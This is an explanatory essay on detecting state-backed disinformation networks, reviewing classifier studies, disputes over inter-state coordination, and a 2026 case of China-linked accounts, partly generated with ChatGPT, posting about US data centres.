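Vargas, Emami and Traynor (2020), in *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis*, tested whether a program could distinguish disinformation campaigns from genuine communities by their coordination patterns alone. They took ten campaigns from Twitter's archives, all active in 2018 or 2019, and four genuine communities: 527 accounts from the US Congress, 568 from the British Parliament, 818 security researchers and 543 random users. They included the politicians because legislators coordinate openly and for legitimate reasons. The data contained 166.3 million tweets.

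The procedure had four steps:

1. For each community and each day, build six networks. One links accounts that reposted each other. The other five link accounts with matching text, reposts, hashtags, mentions or links within one minute.
2. Describe each network by seven numbers: its accounts, its edges, the size of its largest connected component, the average and spread of component sizes, and the average and spread of edges per account. This gives 42 numbers per community. A weekly version merges seven days.
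3. Train a random forest on the previous 60 days.
4. Have it classify a community's new activity as an operation's or a genuine group's.

The table gives the weekly results. The second column shows how many operations and genuine communities each training set contained. The four genuine communities were repeated to reach the number shown.

| Tested on | Operations and genuine communities | Precision | Recall | F1 |
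|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups seen in training | 5 and 15 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Groups seen in training | 2 and 18 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| New groups | 5 and 15 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| New groups | 2 and 18 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.40 |

The high scores show that the program could recognise a group it already knew. With new groups, it caught most operations but raised many false alarms. In the better of the two tests on new groups, a third of the test cases were operations, so the precision and recall imply that the program flagged about 29% of the genuine cases. It was therefore about three times as likely to flag an operation as to flag a genuine community (0.88/0.29). If one community in a hundred were an operation, about 3% of flagged communities would be operations.

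Vargas and colleagues examined the ten days on which the program most often mistook a genuine community for an operation. On three of them, politicians were responding to an event: the 2019 State of the Union address, the president's declaration of a national emergency that February, and Remembrance Sunday in Britain. The other seven had no obvious cause and little coordination.

The operations also differed. One Saudi campaign relied on identical tweets for most of 2018 and then stopped, while a Turkish one used a steady mix of tactics throughout. When the researchers plotted all the activity, each campaign mostly formed its own cluster, so they could learn little about the next campaign from examples of others.

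The test included only four genuine communities, which can't represent all the fans, activists and local news pages on a platform, so false alarms could be more common in practice. The operations ranged from 60 to 23,750 accounts, and network size was one of the program's inputs, so some of its success may come from detecting size rather than coordination. The program also received each community already identified, whereas a real analyst has to find the groups first. Vargas and colleagues concluded that the method needed improvement before deployment, and that forcing a yes-or-no answer would lead to overestimates of how many accounts belong to operations.

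### Do states coordinate with each other?

The choice of control group can also reverse a finding. *Evidence of Inter-state Coordination amongst State-backed Information Operations* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) examined 84,262 accounts from Twitter's archives and reported strategic cooperation among the operations of 13 states. The study linked accounts from different states whenever one reposted, quoted, mentioned or replied to another.

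Wang and colleagues assume that every interaction between two state-linked accounts is coordinated, so their analysis presupposes much of what it would need to show. The data contain about 36,000 interactions between states, equal to roughly 0.03% of the 120 million tweets. Wang and colleagues report that for 10 of the 13 states this activity followed a different timetable from the state's own internal operation, which they take as a sign of a separate effort. However, a dispute in the news could also produce a burst of replies between accounts that were not working together.

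Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interaction Patterns*, asked whether genuine users in the same discussions did the same thing. They used the control accounts that Seckin and colleagues had collected for 26 campaigns, and compared accounts on five similarity traces as well as direct reposts and replies. For the direct interactions, they gave each account a suspiciousness score towards another state's operation:

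score = (interactions with that operation / all the account's interactions) × (interactions with that operation / posts by that operation)

Suppose an account made 50 reposts, ten of them from an operation that published 200 posts. Its score is 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01. An account that made 5,000 reposts, ten of them from an operation with 20,000 posts, scores 0.002 × 0.0005 = 0.000001. The formula therefore discounts contact between very active accounts and very large operations.

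Pantè and colleagues then ran 197 Mann–Whitney tests, which check whether the values in one set tend to rank above those in another, to compare operation accounts with controls. In the raw totals, the Egyptian and Emirati operation seemed to have ties to Qatar's, and Iran's to Cuba's. After the comparison with controls, no pair of states stood out. The p-values for Egypt and the UAE with Qatar were 0.49 for reposts and 0.44 for replies, and the lowest they list for any pair is 0.39. None of these is significant at the 0.05 level, even without a correction for the number of tests. Egypt and the UAE had been running an operation against Qatar, so posts about the same dispute may be enough to explain the raw tie.

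This shows that the earlier evidence of cooperation between states was too weak, but states may still cooperate. The control data lacks six of the 13 states, including Saudi Arabia, whose accounts started the most interactions with other states. The test also compares whole sets of accounts, so a few accounts that liaised between two large operations would hardly affect the result. The control accounts' short histories may even have made real ties harder to detect, because one reply to a foreign account is a larger share of 50 posts than of 5,000.

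### Evidence from outside the network

Like a second matching trace, outside evidence helps only if the innocent explanation for the similarity would not also produce it. The community that Vargas and colleagues' program flagged, for example, had about a 3% chance of being an operation. Suppose that half of all operations, but only one in a hundred genuine communities, registered most of their accounts within a few days. Finding this pattern in the flagged community would multiply the odds that it was an operation by 50, raising the probability to about 60%. This calculation assumes that the two kinds of evidence are independent.

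Reading what the accounts posted can reveal inconsistent personas. *The #Americans* (2026), by Graphika, a company that tracks online networks, covers accounts linked to Spamouflage, a long-running pro-China operation. The accounts posed as American voters before the November midterms. One posted both for and against Donald Trump and supported the American Communist Party. All three groups in the study sometimes used full-width punctuation, the wide characters that a Chinese-language keyboard produces. That suggests a Chinese-speaking typist, but many genuine American voters also use such keyboards.

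An account's history can show how it was used before. The Communist-supporting account, which had more than 200,000 followers, had been a Philippine culture blog and was inactive from 2022 to 2024. *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X* (Tang, 2026) reports that Graphika could not tell whether somebody had hijacked the account or the original operator had sold it or otherwise lost control. A search for recent bulk registrations would miss accounts like this, because an operator who buys or steals an old account also acquires its creation date.

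Analysts can learn about the people who set up an operation from its shared infrastructure, whatever its accounts post. For example, Alethea found that the redirect server behind the Doppelgänger links handled traffic from 16 throwaway domains. Strangers seldom use the same private server, though they often share the same news story. Commercial link shorteners and hosting companies serve many unrelated customers, so matches on those are much weaker evidence.

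Platforms can also see the internet addresses, login patterns and devices behind accounts, which may connect accounts that never post anything similar. DiResta, who analysed such networks at the Stanford Internet Observatory, explains in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again* (2026) that technical signals might give a platform confidence that a network operates from China without establishing who runs it, whether the government directs it or whether it achieves anything.

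### The data-centre accounts

A case from 2026 shows how these kinds of evidence can be combined. In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described a group of ChatGPT users, probably in China, who had generated comments and cartoons blaming AI data centres for higher electricity bills. In late August, X said it had found a farm of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, 200 of which were posting about American AI and energy policy. The hashtag #capacityauction appears in both OpenAI's report and screenshots that X published, so the two companies were probably describing the same activity.

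| Evidence | What it added | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Shared hashtag and news links | A way to find the posts | Whether the writers were worried residents |
| Prompts in Simplified Chinese asking for comments in American voices | Deception about identity, and a likely origin in China | Who had ordered the work |
| Work reports that the users uploaded to ChatGPT | Plans for lasting accounts that would escape detection | The client, though OpenAI thought it was probably a provincial government body |
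| X's internal investigation | The size of the wider farm | How X connected the accounts, and who ran them |
| An archive of suspended accounts at Clemson University | The posts' dates and engagement | Whether other accounts in the farm did better |

Similarity alone would have been weak evidence here. Several posts linked to genuine local coverage of a power capacity auction in which the price had hit its cap. An annoyed householder could have shared the same articles with the same hashtag.

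Most similarity methods would not have compared these accounts. According to Stan, each had posted two or three times before X suspended it, far below the usual activity thresholds. Darren Linvill, a researcher at Clemson, searched the archive for the hashtag and found 90 posts, all from January. At least 59 of them had received no engagement, and Linvill called the episode a "non-story".

OpenAI found a more informative shared item in a second group, which criticised American tariffs. Accounts from this group and from another that spread false claims about a ChatGPT data leak quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours. OpenAI checked everyone who had quoted it and found only accounts that looked inauthentic, all created in late 2025 and with few or no followers. The match would have meant much less if ordinary users had quoted the post too. One account had also posted images that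 an earlier Chinese operation had used, but OpenAI judged this insufficient to establish a connection.

The decisive evidence existed only because the operators used an American company's product. OpenAI notes that China's "cyber special operations" emphasise running open-weight models on local machines, which would leave no prompts for an American company to examine.

### When the suspects are ordinary people

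X's statement referred to "a legitimate debate", but some people who repeated it treated the debate itself as coming from China. The Washington Free Beacon's *Chinese Fake Accounts Push Anti-Data Center Drive* (2026) quotes an investor at Sequoia who wrote that "the negative sentiment started with China". A Democratic congressman spoke of foreign psychological operations dividing Americans, and Senator Ted Cruz agreed. The accounts had shared an article from the *Southern Maryland Chronicle*, a local news site, and its owner had to explain that the site had no relationship with the accounts.

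The headline of Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) goes well beyond what 200 accounts show. The article reports a University of Pennsylvania survey from early August in which 61% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, up 12 points since the winter. Jim Prosser, a former head of corporate communications at Twitter, told Axios that the "psyop" label was big technology companies' new message for changing the conversation. The accusers also had interests of their own, since OpenAI and the AI businesses of X's owner, Elon Musk, depend on data centres. This doesn't make their findings false, but it is a good reason to want evidence that outsiders can check.

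Free-speech critics of this work worry most about what officials do with such labels. Reason (2023) argued that internal Twitter documents and a lawsuit by Louisiana and Missouri showed officials pressing companies to suppress views they disliked. DiResta, who helped run the Election Integrity Partnership, disputes a similar charge against it. By DiResta's count, the State Department's Global Engagement Center sent the partnership 15 relevant tips, of which 13 mentioned foreign state media. The partnership passed nine to platforms, which made their own decisions, and no tip included a request to censor anyone. DiResta is defending their own work, but the activity they describe is much smaller than mass censorship. These figures don't settle the broader complaint about pressure from officials, which also concerns other channels.

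Politicians across the spectrum make accusations without any network analysis. *Don't Hype the Disinformation Threat* argues that they blame foreign powers for problems with domestic origins, often without evidence. Viral posts in 2026 claimed that Ukrainian drone strikes on data centres of the Russian technology company Yandex had silenced Russian-run accounts among supporters of the AfD, MAGA and Reform UK. Graphika's data showed no notable change in those communities, according to a summary accompanying its *Same Schmitz, Different Day*.

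A false positive can get a user's account locked or suspended, the outcome that Vargas and colleagues feared from overconfident classifiers. Exaggerated accusations can also help the operation they are meant to expose. A study that Reason quotes suggests that Russia's 2016 campaign may have had its largest effects "by convincing Americans that its campaign was successful".

### When nobody looks

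The harm from missed operations depends on what they are trying to do. There is little evidence that they change many votes. Columbia Journalism Review describes a study that matched survey answers from about 1,400 Americans with their exposure to Russian accounts on Twitter in 2016. One per cent of users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and the researchers found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in attitudes. A Lawfare article reported that Russian accounts mostly joined stories already circulating in American media.

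Coordinated accounts can also have purposes other than persuasion. Linvill told the Associated Press that Spamouflage was bad at imitating Americans but more effective at suppressing information, because its accounts "very frequently attack and harass members of the Chinese diaspora community". The users behind the data-centre posts had also asked ChatGPT to write insults aimed at Li Ying, a Chinese dissident, but it refused. If a detector missed accounts like these, their targets would remain exposed to harassment, even if no American voter saw the posts.

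Spam can also silence people by crowding them out, whatever its purpose. DFRLab's *Spambots continue to suppress speech and enable harassment of the Chinese community* (2024) reports that spam accounts filled the replies to Chinese-language political posts on X with sexual advertisements in 2023. Three bloggers said this had made users less willing to join discussions, though the spammers' purpose may have been purely commercial.

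Those who want more detection argue that research has shrunk while the activity continues. *Countering foreign influence on elections and democracy requires more—not less—research*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reports evidence of foreign actions against roughly a quarter of the elections held in 2024. From 2019 to 2024, DiResta's former group at Stanford published more than 70 analyses of influence operations and platform removals, many using data the platforms supplied.

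Outsiders can use such data to expose operations and to correct exaggerated claims. In October 2022, Twitter gave researchers 705,864 tweets from six networks, three connected to China and three to Iran, that had targeted that year's midterms. Within a week, the researchers reported that 84% of the tweets had received no likes. In 2026, X named none of the 200 accounts it had found, and Linvill could check its claim only because Clemson had kept the suspended accounts' posts.
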